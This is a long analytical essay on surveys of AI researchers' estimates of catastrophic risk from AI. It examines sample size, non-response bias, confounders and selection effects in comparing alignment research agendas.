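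The similar result appears much more dramatic, but it is unreliable because two tables in the paper contradict each other. In one, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The other gives both groups a median of 5% for the same outcome. A median of 5% means that at least half the group answered 5% or less, so 71% cannot have answered above 10%, and at least one table must contain a mistake. The figures of 9% and 5% come from a separate question and do not have this problem.

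Safety researchers are probably not responsible for the overall median. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, only 10.3% of respondents had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and almost any safety researcher would be among them. Respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little still gave a median of 5%. But the sample may contain a useful number of safety researchers. If a quarter of that 10.3% worked on safety, there would be about 70 of them, ten times as many as in Field's averages. One question about their agenda would have made a rough comparison possible.

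The survey also shows that people can want more safety research without expecting a disaster. About 70% of respondents said society should give safety research higher priority, even though the median risk estimate was 5% on most versions of the question. The survey treated safety research as a single category, with interpretability, formal verification and policy research as examples, so the answers don't show which kind respondents wanted more of.

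### Newer surveys and expert panels

All of these answers date from 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 and announced in October 2025 that results were coming soon, but they do not seem to have been published. Early in 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large survey of experts. In November, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 language models and used the 2023 survey as the human benchmark.

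The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has directly compared different kinds of experts. In a 2022 tournament, which Grace and colleagues summarise, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
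| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1–4.03% |
| Superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting) | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |

The existential-risk experts gave the highest median, but there were only 15 of them and their interval overlaps heavily with the AI experts'. The superforecasters differed much more clearly, with a median about an eighth of the AI experts'. Skill or training in forecasting may therefore be worth recording in any survey that compares agendas, because a gap between theorists and experimenters might partly reflect how each group is used to handling small probabilities.

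The institute launched a standing panel in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the first three rounds of questions covered AI progress, scientific discovery, and adoption and social impact. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote detailed explanations, which could eventually reveal much about why they disagree. But the institute does not appear to have published catastrophe probabilities from the panel, or any comparison between safety researchers and other experts.

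One of the panel's best-known figures, 23%, also needs careful interpretation. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, the report originally presented it as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that events most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert could have answered 23% either because they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario or because they saw a 23% chance that everyone would. The institute corrected the wording after the criticism.

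### What carries over to alignment research

The gap in risk estimates between safety researchers and other AI researchers is poor evidence that estimates also differ between safety agendas. Someone who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated has little reason to spend a career preventing them, so the choice to work on safety probably explains much of the gap. Theorists, control researchers, interpretability researchers and experimenters have all made that choice, so any differences among them would need another explanation.

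The similarity between academia and industry weakens the general idea that practical experience with AI makes people optimistic, although a university researcher may be just as hands-on as an engineer at a company. It also leaves open whether a particular kind of alignment research makes people optimistic, because most respondents in both places build or study AI systems for purposes other than safety.

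Familiarity could matter within alignment too. Some concepts in Field's survey, such as coherent extrapolated volition, appear mainly in the theoretical literature. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed, and a researcher who trains monitors for AI agents may never have needed the concept. If reading such work makes people more worried, theorists would tend to give higher risk estimates than experimenters, as the popular story predicts. This is worth testing, but a weak correlation among people who mostly work outside the field gives little reason to expect that pattern.

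Wording effects are a safer guide, because AI Impacts randomly assigned large groups of respondents to different wordings. Alignment researchers have thought more about these questions and may be less easily swayed by wording, but a survey would have to check this before treating a small difference between agendas as real.

Field's agreement scale would be a bad choice for such a survey because it can hide large differences in risk estimates. His seven safety researchers' ratings of "catastrophic risks are overstated" add up to 11, and the lowest possible total is 7, so at least three of them must have chosen "strongly disagree". A theorist who puts the risk of catastrophe at 80% and an experimenter who puts it at 15% could both give that answer.

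## What small and self-selected samples can show

A survey could record each respondent's research agenda, ask them all the same well-worded question and still give the wrong answer. It may have so few respondents that the averages depend on who happened to be in the sample, or the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. More answers reduce only the first problem. If worried experimenters ignore a survey and hopeful ones fill it in, ten times as many answers will have the same bias and a smaller margin of error.

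### How many people a comparison needs

The power of a survey is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when there is a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To compare the average risk estimates of two equally large groups, they need roughly this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ gap².

The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and the 0.84 from the 80% power. SD, the standard deviation, measures how widely answers spread around the average. It was about 24 percentage points among the leaders who answered the 2026 Summit survey. If answers within each agenda vary by about as much, finding a 10-point gap takes 2 × 7.84 × 576 ÷ 100, or about 90 people per agenda. Finding a 5-point gap takes four times as many.

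With only 15 people on each agenda, the same formula gives a gap of about 25 points. Smaller real gaps can still reach significance, but a gap of 10 points would do so only about one time in five.

When one group is small, adding people to the larger group does little to help a survey detect smaller gaps between them. With 15 theorists and 300 experimenters, the smallest gap the survey could reliably find is about 18 points, and no number of extra experimenters would bring that below 17.

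Comparing all four agendas requires an even larger sample, because they form six pairs. With a Bonferroni correction for six comparisons, 2.64 replaces 1.96 in the formula. The required sample is then about 140 people per agenda, or 560 in total.

### A field of several hundred people

There may not be enough alignment researchers for a survey with 560 respondents. In September 2025, 68 known organisations and research groups had the equivalent of about 620 people working full-time on technical AI safety. That number had been growing by about 21% a year, which would bring it to nearly 800 by the end of 2026. The survey would then need responses from about 70% of them.

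The split between agendas is a bigger obstacle. About 120 of the 620 worked at organisations classed under interpretability, 11 at those devoted to control and 13 at those devoted to theory. Because each organisation is classed under only one agenda, these figures omit control researchers at Google DeepMind and count all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff as interpretability researchers. But even if the true number of theorists were five times as high, it would be well short of 140.

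The total also depends on who is included. The figure for the Center for Human-Compatible AI was 10, but a researcher there put it at about 18. Chinese groups are largely missing. Arb Research estimates that 500 or more people tune model behaviour, and including them would nearly double the total. Research fellowships expected another 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish their programmes in 2026, so a survey that counted fellows as alignment researchers could easily sample mostly newcomers.

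A small field does have one advantage. When a survey reaches a large part of a population, little is left to chance, and statisticians shrink the margin of error by multiplying it by

√((N − n) ÷ (N − 1)),

where N is the size of the population and n the number who answered. Suppose there are 20 theorists and 15 of them answer. The usual 95% margin around their average would be about 12 points either way, but the correction roughly halves it to 6. If all 20 answered, there would be no sampling error at all. Likewise, if each of the four agendas had 150 people, 73 answers from each would be as good as 140 from an unlimited population. That would take a response rate of just under half, which is above the 38% in Bensinger's survey and below the 56% that Clarke and colleagues achieved.

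The correction is valid only for claims about the people now in the field, and only if the five who didn't answer are missing by chance. Whether theory tends to attract pessimists is a question about everyone who might become a theorist, and the current 20 are a small sample of that group.

### Averages of lopsided answers

The formula for sample size is for comparing means, and means are a poor summary of risk estimates. Most people in the surveys of safety researchers answered below 50%, but a few gave much higher estimates. In a group of 15, changing one answer from 5% to 95% raises the mean by six percentage points.

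One common remedy is to compare medians, and another is to convert each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), before averaging. Log-odds stretch the ends of the scale, so moving from 1% to 10% counts as a change of 2.4, while moving from 50% to 59% counts as only 0.36. The two invented groups below show how much the choice can matter.

| Group | Answers | Mean | Median | Average log-odds, converted back |
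|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 90% | 22% | 5% | 9% |
| B | 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% | 20% | 20% | 19% |

Group A is slightly more worried by the mean, but group B is much more worried by either of the other measures. The second result seems a fairer description of four of the five people in each group.

Medians can jump when many people choose the same round numbers, and if answers followed a bell curve, a median would need about 57% more respondents than a mean for the same precision. Log-odds are undefined for answers of 0% or 100%, and they give great weight to differences between tiny numbers. On that scale, 0.1% is as far from 0.0001% as it is from 50%, although few people could explain why they picked one tiny number over the other. Publishing every answer, as Bensinger did, is safest because readers can then try means, medians and log-odds themselves.

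### Why significant gaps tend to be too large

A small survey that finds a significant difference will probably exaggerate it. Suppose the true gap between theorists and experimenters is 5 points, and many teams each survey 15 theorists and 15 experimenters. With a standard deviation of 24 points, a gap must exceed about 17 points to be significant, so any team with a significant result will report more than three times the true gap. The table gives the average size of the significant results in four cases.

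| People per agenda | True gap | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 points | 9% | 21 points |
| 15 | 10 points | 21% | 22 points |
| 90 | 5 points | 29% | 9 points |
| 90 | 10 points | 80% | 11 points |

With 15 people per agenda, the statistically significant gaps are about the same size whether the true difference is 5 points or 10, so readers can infer almost nothing about the true difference from their size. About one in 15 of the significant results in the first row would be in the wrong direction.

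When a study has low power, its statistically significant results tend to overstate the effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse. This happens because only extreme estimates can cross the significance threshold, as Wickelmaier (2021) explains in *Simulating the Power of Statistical Tests*. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a simulation by Gelman and Carlin in which, at 6% power, significant results overstated the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them had the wrong sign.

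*Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) treats it as a fallacy to infer that an effect must be large because a tiny study detected it, since noise can also push a small effect over the significance threshold. Confidence intervals have a related problem. According to *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020), when power is below 50%, the intervals around significant results contain the true value less often than they should. Correcting for multiple comparisons lowers power, so it can make significant estimates more exaggerated. If a team surveys 15 people on each of four agendas and applies a strict correction, it will report fewer false differences, but any differences it does report will be even more inflated.

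Small samples can still reveal very large differences, such as the one between the MIRI and OpenAI staff in Bensinger's survey. Their median answers to his first question differed by 67.5 points, though a larger survey would probably find a smaller gap.

### What the missing answers could hide

All these calculations assume that the people who answered are like those who didn't. A reader can check how much the results depend on this assumption by recalculating them as if everyone who didn't answer held the most extreme views possible.

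In one comparison from Bensinger's survey, 67% of technical researchers and 25% of strategy researchers put the risk above 10%. About 38% of the people he invited responded. We assume here that the response rate was the same in both groups, and we ignore the small number of respondents.

| Assumption about the 62% who did not answer | Technical researchers above 10% | Strategy researchers above 10% |
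|---|---|---|
| None would have answered above 10% | 0.38 × 67% = 25.5% | 0.38 × 25% = 9.5% |
| All would have answered above 10% | 25.5% + 62% = 87.5% | 9.5% + 62% = 71.5% |

The gap among respondents was 42 points. Among everyone invited, it could be anything from 25.5 − 71.5 = −46 points to 87.5 − 9.5 = +78 points, so the survey alone cannot show which group was more worried. Surveying thousands of people at the same response rate would not fix this. About 70% of each group would have to answer for the direction of a 42-point gap to be certain. A 10-point gap would require 91%.

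Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski have combined both kinds of error in a single figure for polls, which *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) recommends reporting in place of the usual margin. For a yes-or-no question, with response rate *r* and *N* respondents, it is

total margin of error = ½ √(*r*² ÷ *N* + (1 − *r*)²).

The first term shrinks as more people answer, but the second depends only on the response rate, which matters for very large surveys. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries. Unlike AI Impacts' survey, it suggests that they are not concerned about such a threat. AI Impacts gives a response rate of 4% for a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which appears to be the same survey. The table applies the formula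 to surveys of very different sizes.

| Survey | Answers | Response rate | Error if non-respondents resemble respondents | Total margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | 75 | 56% | 6 points | 22 points |
| Bensinger | 44 | 38% | 8 points | 31 points |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 1 point | 43 points |
| Field | 111 | 10% | 5 points | 45 points |
| UCL | over 4,000 | 4% | 1 point | 48 points |

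By this measure, Bensinger's 44 answers are worth more than UCL's 4,000. (The UCL result also differs for a simpler reason. The team asked "What worries you most about AI?", and someone who puts extinction at 10% could honestly answer "misinformation".)

Reported majorities also need to be read alongside the response rate. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If, for example, 15% of those invited to a survey respond and 55% of respondents favour something, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 8% to 93%, because the views of the other 85% are unknown.

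These worst cases implausibly assume that every missing technical researcher is an optimist and every missing strategy researcher a pessimist. It is more useful to ask how different the missing people would need to be to change the conclusion. Bensinger's 42-point gap would vanish if 33% of the missing technical researchers had estimates above 10%, compared with 67% of those who answered, and 59% of the missing strategy researchers did, compared with 25% of those who answered. Differences of 34 points in opposite directions seem unlikely, but much smaller ones would cancel a 10-point gap.

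### Do people decline because of their views?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* interviewed researchers whom AI Impacts had invited to its 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face didn't answer because she doesn't usually reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that such surveys mostly reach junior people and those keen to be heard.

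To limit this bias, AI Impacts described the topic in its 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of people who answered at least one question finished the survey. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had stayed away because of their opinions. The team also looked up non-respondents' backgrounds. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher risk estimates, so their lower participation reduced the survey's overall risk estimates.

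This is good evidence against a large bias in the overall median, especially since people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. It is less reassuring for a comparison of agendas, where the important question is whether non-response differs between them. AI Impacts' best check would not work for alignment researchers, because almost all of them have thought about the risk a great deal.

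### How recruitment shapes a sample

The sampling frame (the list or channel from which a survey draws its respondents) can create or hide a gap between agendas. AE Studio recruited its alignment researchers through an open link on LessWrong. Nobody knows how many eligible people saw the link, so readers cannot calculate a response rate or the bounds.

Suppose nearly all theorists read a forum like this and put the risk at 40% on average. Only a fifth of experimenters read it, mostly the worried ones, and they average 35%. The rest average about 16%, so the average for all experimenters is about 20%. A survey on the forum would find a gap of 5 points when the true gap is about 20. If the forum attracted mainly hopeful experimenters instead, the survey would exaggerate the gap.

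When organisers invite people from a list, it is clear who was asked, but the list reflects the organisers' idea of who belongs on it. In the discussion under *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger compared his invitations with those of Clarke and colleagues. He had asked for people who research long-term AI topics, while they had wanted people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI. He guessed that his wording would bring in more alignment researchers who had thought little about forecasting, and that theirs would bring in more people who had made a careful forecast but worked mainly on something else, such as biosecurity. He also thought that his much shorter survey might attract busier or less interested people. Both lists are reasonable, but they would give different samples of the same agenda.

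Selection can also happen at publication. The Summit's results cover only the attendees who agreed to make their answers public, and whether they agreed may depend on what they answered. One person in the discussion of Bensinger's survey recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% in an earlier survey because it might make the community seem weird. Bensinger likewise suspected that people with high estimates are more reluctant to state them in public. If so, published answers would make researchers look more hopeful than they are. But another commenter pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower estimates than Bensinger's, a difference that anonymity cannot explain.

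Respondents may also adjust their answers to what they think the surveyor believes. Bensinger ran his survey after a public argument in which he criticised an analysis for giving certain AI risks a low probability, and some respondents may have followed that argument. A theorist who shares his outlook might feel freer to answer 80% than an experimenter would feel to give an answer they expect him to disagree with. AI Impacts found that invitations with different logos and affiliations got similar response rates, so recognising the surveyor may not matter much in a worldwide survey of strangers. But in a field of several hundred people, many respondents will know the person asking.

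### The Harvard audience

Respondents to a survey at Harvard University in March 2026 were heavily self-selected. About 180 people came to a talk by Soares based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and then the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 more. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives results for the 89 people whose two sets of responses they could match.

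| | Audience before | Audience after | Other surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment | 50.5% | 56.9% | 16.2% (AI researchers, 2023) |
| Median | 40–60% band | 60–80% band | 5% (AI researchers, 2023) |
| Agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 93% | 96% | 70% (US voters, 2023); about 40% (Harvard undergraduates, 2024) |

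Before the talk, 57% of the audience put the risk at 40% or higher. The usual margin of error for that figure is about 10 points, so the survey gives a fairly precise picture of people who would attend a talk with that title. It is not evidence of what AI researchers think, since only eight of the 89 respondents were faculty or academic researchers and about half worked outside academia. The wording may also have raised the estimates, because Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference.

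The medians make the talk seem more persuasive than it was. The median answer moved up one band, from a midpoint of 50% to 70%, but the mean rose by only six points and 61% of people didn't change their answer.

The timing also affected a comparison between groups. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as newcomers. Afterwards, those with more prior knowledge gave lower estimates (a rank correlation of −0.25, p = 0.01), because newcomers had raised theirs while the ten self-described experts had barely changed theirs. Someone who surveyed the room only at the end might have concluded that expertise makes people less worried, when the talk itself had produced the difference. A survey of alignment researchers at a conference or after a widely read essay could mislead in the same way if the conference or essay changed estimates more among researchers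 on some agendas than on others.

### Checks for any reported difference

- **Find the smallest group.** With a standard deviation of 24 points, a survey can reliably detect a gap of about 67 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) points, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. A significant gap from a survey too small to detect a plausible one is probably exaggerated.
- **Look for the number invited.** Without it, the result describes only the people who answered.
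- **Try the worst case.** For a gap between two percentages, multiply the gap by the response rate and subtract the percentage who didn't answer. If the result is above zero, non-response cannot have reversed the direction.
- **Compare response rates by agenda.** A good overall rate can hide a group that hardly answered.
- **Change the summary.** See whether the mean, the median and the share above a threshold all point the same way, and whether they still do without the most extreme answer or the largest employer.
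- **Count the comparisons.** Four agendas give six pairs, and asking about both risk and timelines makes it twelve.
- **Ask what respondents had just heard, and from whom.** Answers collected after a talk or a public argument may reflect the event more than the respondents' usual views.

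## Other explanations for a difference, and the direction of cause

If a large survey with a high response rate found that theorists give higher risk estimates than experimenters, the difference would be real, but its cause would still be unknown. Working on theory might make people pessimistic, pessimists might go into theory, or a third factor, called a confounder, might influence both a person's agenda and their estimate.

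### Seven possible confounders

The most obvious confounder is a researcher's employer. Managers decide which projects get money and staff, and colleagues who talk every day tend to develop similar opinions. If the founders of an institute are both pessimistic and fond of mathematics, they will probably hire pessimistic theorists, even if the two traits are unrelated. Bensinger asked respondents about their employers but not their research agendas. Berg and colleagues also let respondents name their employer but report no risk estimates.

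The year someone joined the field could have a similar effect. A person who started in 2012 had no capable language model to experiment on, so they probably went into theory, and they learned the subject from arguments about a sudden takeover. A person who started in 2024 could choose from more experimental jobs and had probably used a helpful chatbot before reading any of those arguments. The theorists who joined earlier could then be more worried even if their daily work had no effect on their views. About 40% of AE Studio's respondents had been in the field for at least two years, but without risk estimates nobody can check whether they were more worried than the newcomers.

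Seniority is related to the year of entry but has different effects. Senior researchers can usually choose their agenda, while junior ones often take whatever project a supervisor offers. Senior researchers have also had more time to form an opinion about the risk, and those who became hopeless or lost interest may have left before reaching a senior post. AI Impacts compared risk estimates by seniority, but only for AI researchers in general. Relevant unpublished data on safety researchers may exist. A commenter on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a forum post about attracting more safety researchers, offered to share several unpublished surveys with interested readers, including one that asked for p(doom).

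Training matters because mathematicians and philosophers are more likely to end up in theory, and software engineers in experiments. It may also affect how much someone trusts long arguments without data, which include many arguments for a high p(doom). *Expert Survey* recorded people's expertise, but in categories too broad to help. AE Studio found that men and women had different views on whether alignment research requires an engineering-style background. Gender may therefore also be a confounder, though the sample contained only about a dozen women, or about one for every nine men.

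Differences in timelines probably raise experimenters' risk estimates relative to theorists', which is the opposite of the popular story. Someone who expects AGI in three years has a good reason to choose control, or other work that could be ready in time, over a mathematical programme that may take decades. In the 2026 Summit survey, people with shorter timelines also gave slightly higher risk estimates. Ignoring timelines in a survey could therefore hide a real difference in the other direction. In the UCL survey of AI researchers, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), 5% of those who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. This hints at the same link between timelines and worry, but the question was only whether AGI was inevitable, and someone can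 believe that without expecting it soon.

Views on governance could make theorists' risk estimates higher or lower than other researchers'. A researcher who expects governments to do nothing will give a higher estimate of overall risk and may prefer methods that a company in a hurry could adopt quickly. One who expects a long international pause will give a lower estimate and have more time for theory. But a theorist who wants a pause, as Kosoy does, could be very worried if she thinks nobody will agree to one. AE Studio asked whether researchers supported a pause or slowdown, not whether they expected one.

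Temperament is the hardest of the seven to judge. Anxious people may give higher estimates, and people who can work for years without clear feedback may prefer theory, but it isn't obvious that these are the same people. AE Studio's respondents scored above the general population on neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions), openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, but this doesn't show whether theorists are more anxious than experimenters. The respondents' personality and moral values together predicted their opinions about alignment better than chance. Berg added in a comment that the best predictor of their opinion on a pause was how much moral weight they gave to liberty. This result comes from the same exploratory analysis that linked self-control to support for AI control, and it deserves the same caution.

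### Two organisations

A confounder can account for all of a difference, as an invented example shows. Organisation A has 20 theorists and 5 experimenters, and everyone there puts the risk of catastrophe at 60%. Organisation B has 5 theorists and 20 experimenters, and everyone there puts it at 15%.

| | Theorists | Experimenters |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation A | 20 people at 60% | 5 people at 60% |
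| Organisation B | 5 people at 15% | 20 people at 15% |
| Mean across both | 51% | 24% |

The theorists' mean is (20 × 60 + 5 × 15) ÷ 25 = 51%, and the experimenters' is (5 × 60 + 20 × 15) ÷ 25 = 24%. A survey that pooled the two organisations would report a gap of 27 percentage points, although theorists and experimenters in the same building agree exactly. The size of the gap depends on two things, how unevenly the organisations divide the agendas and how much their staff disagree:

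gap = (80% − 20%) × (60 − 15) = 27 points.

The first bracket is the share of theorists who work at A minus the share of experimenters who do. If both organisations employed the same mix of theorists and experimenters, that bracket and the pooled gap would both be zero.

The usual remedy is to adjust for employer. In the simplest version, an analyst compares theorists with experimenters within each organisation and averages the differences. Here both differences are zero, so the analyst would conclude that agendas have no effect. That conclusion would be correct if each organisation had recruited people with no fixed opinion, assigned them to projects and gradually led them to adopt its prevailing view.

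### When adjusting for employer is a mistake

The same table could have come about in another way. Suppose 50 graduates with similar views enter the field, and 25 go into theory and 25 into experiments. After a few years, working on theory has led 20 of the 25 theorists to put the risk at 60%, while the other five put it at 15%. Among the experimenters, five put it at 60% and 20 at 15%. People then move to join colleagues who share their outlook, so everyone at 60% joins A and everyone at 15% joins B.

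The numbers in the table are the same as before, but now the agenda did change people's beliefs, by 27 points on average. An analyst who adjusts for employer would still estimate an effect of zero, because grouping people by employer now also groups them by belief, and no effect on belief can show up among people who all hold the same one.

Adjusting for employer can also remove a real effect if the agenda leads people to an employer where colleagues then change their minds. A young theorist may have few places to work other than an institute full of pessimists. If colleagues there make them more pessimistic, choosing theory has indirectly raised their risk estimate. Whether to count that effect depends on the question. Someone advising students on how a career in theory may affect their outlook would include it, while someone asking whether theoretical work itself makes people more pessimistic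 would not.

To tell these histories apart, an analyst would need to know what people believed before they joined their employer and before they settled on an agenda. Several of these processes probably happen at once, in which case the pooled gap and the adjusted gap can both be wrong. The gap between MIRI and OpenAI staff in Bensinger's survey is a real example of this problem.

### How beliefs and agendas could affect each other

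Some of the possible causes would be a reason to distrust a group's estimates, and others would not.

People may choose a research agenda because of what they already believe about AI risk. Choosing it makes the belief neither more nor less reliable, because the belief still rests on the same evidence. If pessimists became theorists for this reason, theorists' pessimism cannot count as an expert finding.

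Daily work can also change beliefs through familiarity. A researcher who spends every day with a polite and useful model may come to feel that AI systems are safe, while one who spends every day thinking about deceptive superintelligence may come to feel that disaster is the normal outcome. Both are treating the example they know best as typical of all future systems. Beliefs formed this way are less trustworthy, especially if everyone in an office has had the same experience. An estimate shared by twenty colleagues who persuaded one another is much weaker evidence than one that twenty people reached separately.

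People may also adjust their beliefs to justify the work they already do. An engineer who has spent five years on a safety method has a motive to believe it will work, while a theorist with no useful result yet has a motive to believe everyone else's methods will fail. This would be the worst reason for a gap, because the beliefs would be the same whatever the facts were. But such a motive is easy to invent for any group. Safety researchers get funding if people think the risk is high, while AI developers get customers if people think it is low. A motive is therefore little evidence of bias unless the group's opinions lean in the direction the motive would favor.

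Climate research shows that specialists don't always favour their own subject. Merk, Poenitzsch and Rehdanz (2018), in *Do climate engineering experts display moral hazard behaviour*, looked at experts on one kind of geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), which is reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. These experts saw the risks and benefits of such spraying much as other climate experts did, and they didn't want to spend less than their colleagues on cutting emissions. If people generally talked themselves into their own line of work, the specialists should have been unusually keen on geoengineering. However, some people may study geoengineering because they distrust it, and alignment researchers may be different.

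Finally, the people closest to a line of research may learn its results first. Suppose an experimenter and a theorist both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7. The experimenter then gets a test result that is twice as likely if there will be no catastrophe as if there will be one. The odds become 3 to 14, so the experimenter's estimate falls to about 18%. The theorist, who hasn't seen the result, stays at 30%. In this case the experimenter's estimate is more trustworthy because it takes more evidence into account, and the theorist should move towards it.

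A gap of this kind should close once the results are public, whereas one based on justification should remain. This test is useful but imperfect, because the theorist might object that a model clever enough to deceive its testers would also have passed. In that case the result is equally likely whether or not the model is deceptive, so the theorist has no reason to change the estimate. The gap would then remain because the two disagree about what experiments can show, and neither need be biased.

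Closeness to the technology may also affect how certain people are. O'Donovan and colleagues cite an idea from the sociology of technology, sometimes called the certainty trough, that the people who work most closely with a technology are less sure about it than those one step removed. They think their survey supports this, but the paper does not compare levels of certainty among researchers at different distances from the technology. If they are right, the people who work most closely with AI models should be less likely to give extreme answers, high or low. A theorist who puts the risk at 95% and a distant sceptic who puts it at 0.1% could both have less direct contact with the evidence than an experimenter who puts it at 20%.

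### Selection at entry

Researchers' agendas and their beliefs about risk can be linked even if neither affects the other and no third factor affects both. This can happen if people decide whether to join the field by weighing the risk against how much they could do about it.

In a hypothetical group of nine people considering alignment research, each person puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, 30% or 50% and thinks the line of work open to them could remove 10%, 30% or 50% of that risk. Each combination occurs once, so the two beliefs are unrelated. A person joins if they expect their work to reduce the risk by at least 5 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 50% and thinks their work could remove 10% of it just qualifies, because 50% × 10% is 5 points.

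| Share of the risk their work could remove | Risk estimates of all nine | Estimates of those who join | Mean of those who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10%, 30%, 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 10%, 30%, 50% | 30%, 50% | 40% |
| 50% | 10%, 30%, 50% | 10%, 30%, 50% | 30% |

Among the six who join, the people with the least faith in their work are the most worried, and the correlation between the two beliefs is −0.5. This happens because a high risk can make up for a low chance of success, while people who are neither worried nor hopeful about their work don't join. The correlation would disappear if people applied a separate minimum to each belief. For example, if they required a risk of at least 30% and work that could remove at least 30% of it, four people would join, and their two beliefs would still be unrelated.

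This could produce the popular pattern if theory is unlikely to succeed and most people know it. People would then go into theory only if they thought the danger was extreme, but might take up experiments with a moderate risk estimate because they expected to achieve something. The ratings in *Expert Survey* fit the idea that people see theory as unlikely to succeed, since even those who claimed expertise in theoretical foundations had modest expectations of such research. But none of the surveys asked people how much they expected their own work to help, so the rest of this explanation is a guess.

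Long arguments can also filter out people who find them unconvincing. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) relays the economist Philip Trammell's explanation of how this happens. People who hear an unusual claim look into it, and those who find the first round of arguments unconvincing stop there. The rest raise objections and hear a second round, after which some of them stop too. After several rounds, most of the people who know the arguments well believe them, partly because those who were unconvinced stopped earlier.

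Suppose 1,000 people start listening to a four-step argument. Each person has a 60% chance of accepting any step, independently of the others, and stops listening after rejecting one. Only 216 people hear the fourth step, and 130 of them accept it. Believers can truthfully report that 60% of those who heard the whole argument agree with them. If all 1,000 had heard every step, only 13% would have accepted the whole argument. Each sceptic also looks unreasonable to most other people, because 60% of listeners accept the step that the sceptic rejected.

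Theorists may be more strongly selected than experimenters for already believing the arguments about risk. Much of the theoretical literature consists of long arguments about what very capable agents would do, and a reader who rejects an early step has little reason to spend a career on the later ones. An engineer who accepts only that unreliable AI is a problem can still take a job testing models. The average theorist would then be more convinced of the case for catastrophe than the average experimenter, even if the arguments for it were not especially good.

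None of this shows that the case is wrong, since a sound argument would also lose listeners at every step. One commenter on the post said that reading the critics had made them more worried about AI, because the critics seemed to miss the main points. Noosphere89 accepted that bad replies are some evidence for an argument but thought the filtering limits how much anyone can conclude from them. In a survey, therefore, the share of well-read people who are worried is not a good guide to the strength of the arguments.

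### Heninger's general factor of doom

People might also answer every question about AI from one overall feeling. In *Against a General Factor of Doom* (AI Impacts, 2022), Heninger suggests that many people first decide how bad the future looks and then let that impression determine their answers to specific questions. He thinks they should instead answer each question on its merits and combine the answers into a risk estimate.

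The idea came from a survey about geoengineering. Climate experts who expected severe global damage and had little confidence in efforts to cut emissions were more opposed to geoengineering than their less pessimistic colleagues. Heninger thought it should be the other way around, since people who think the main plan is failing should be more interested in a backup. He guessed that these experts were generally gloomy about the climate, which made every option look bad to them.

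The survey also contains a result that fits his guess poorly. It covered 723 people from 153 countries, who faced very different dangers at home, according to Future Earth's *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?* (2019). In *The future of geoengineering*, Dannenberg explains that she and her co-author, Sonja Zitzelsberger, had expected the pessimists to be more open to geoengineering and were surprised to find the opposite. But experts who expected more damage in their own country were more open to it, as the two had predicted. If a single feeling of doom were behind the experts' answers, both results should have gone in the same direction.

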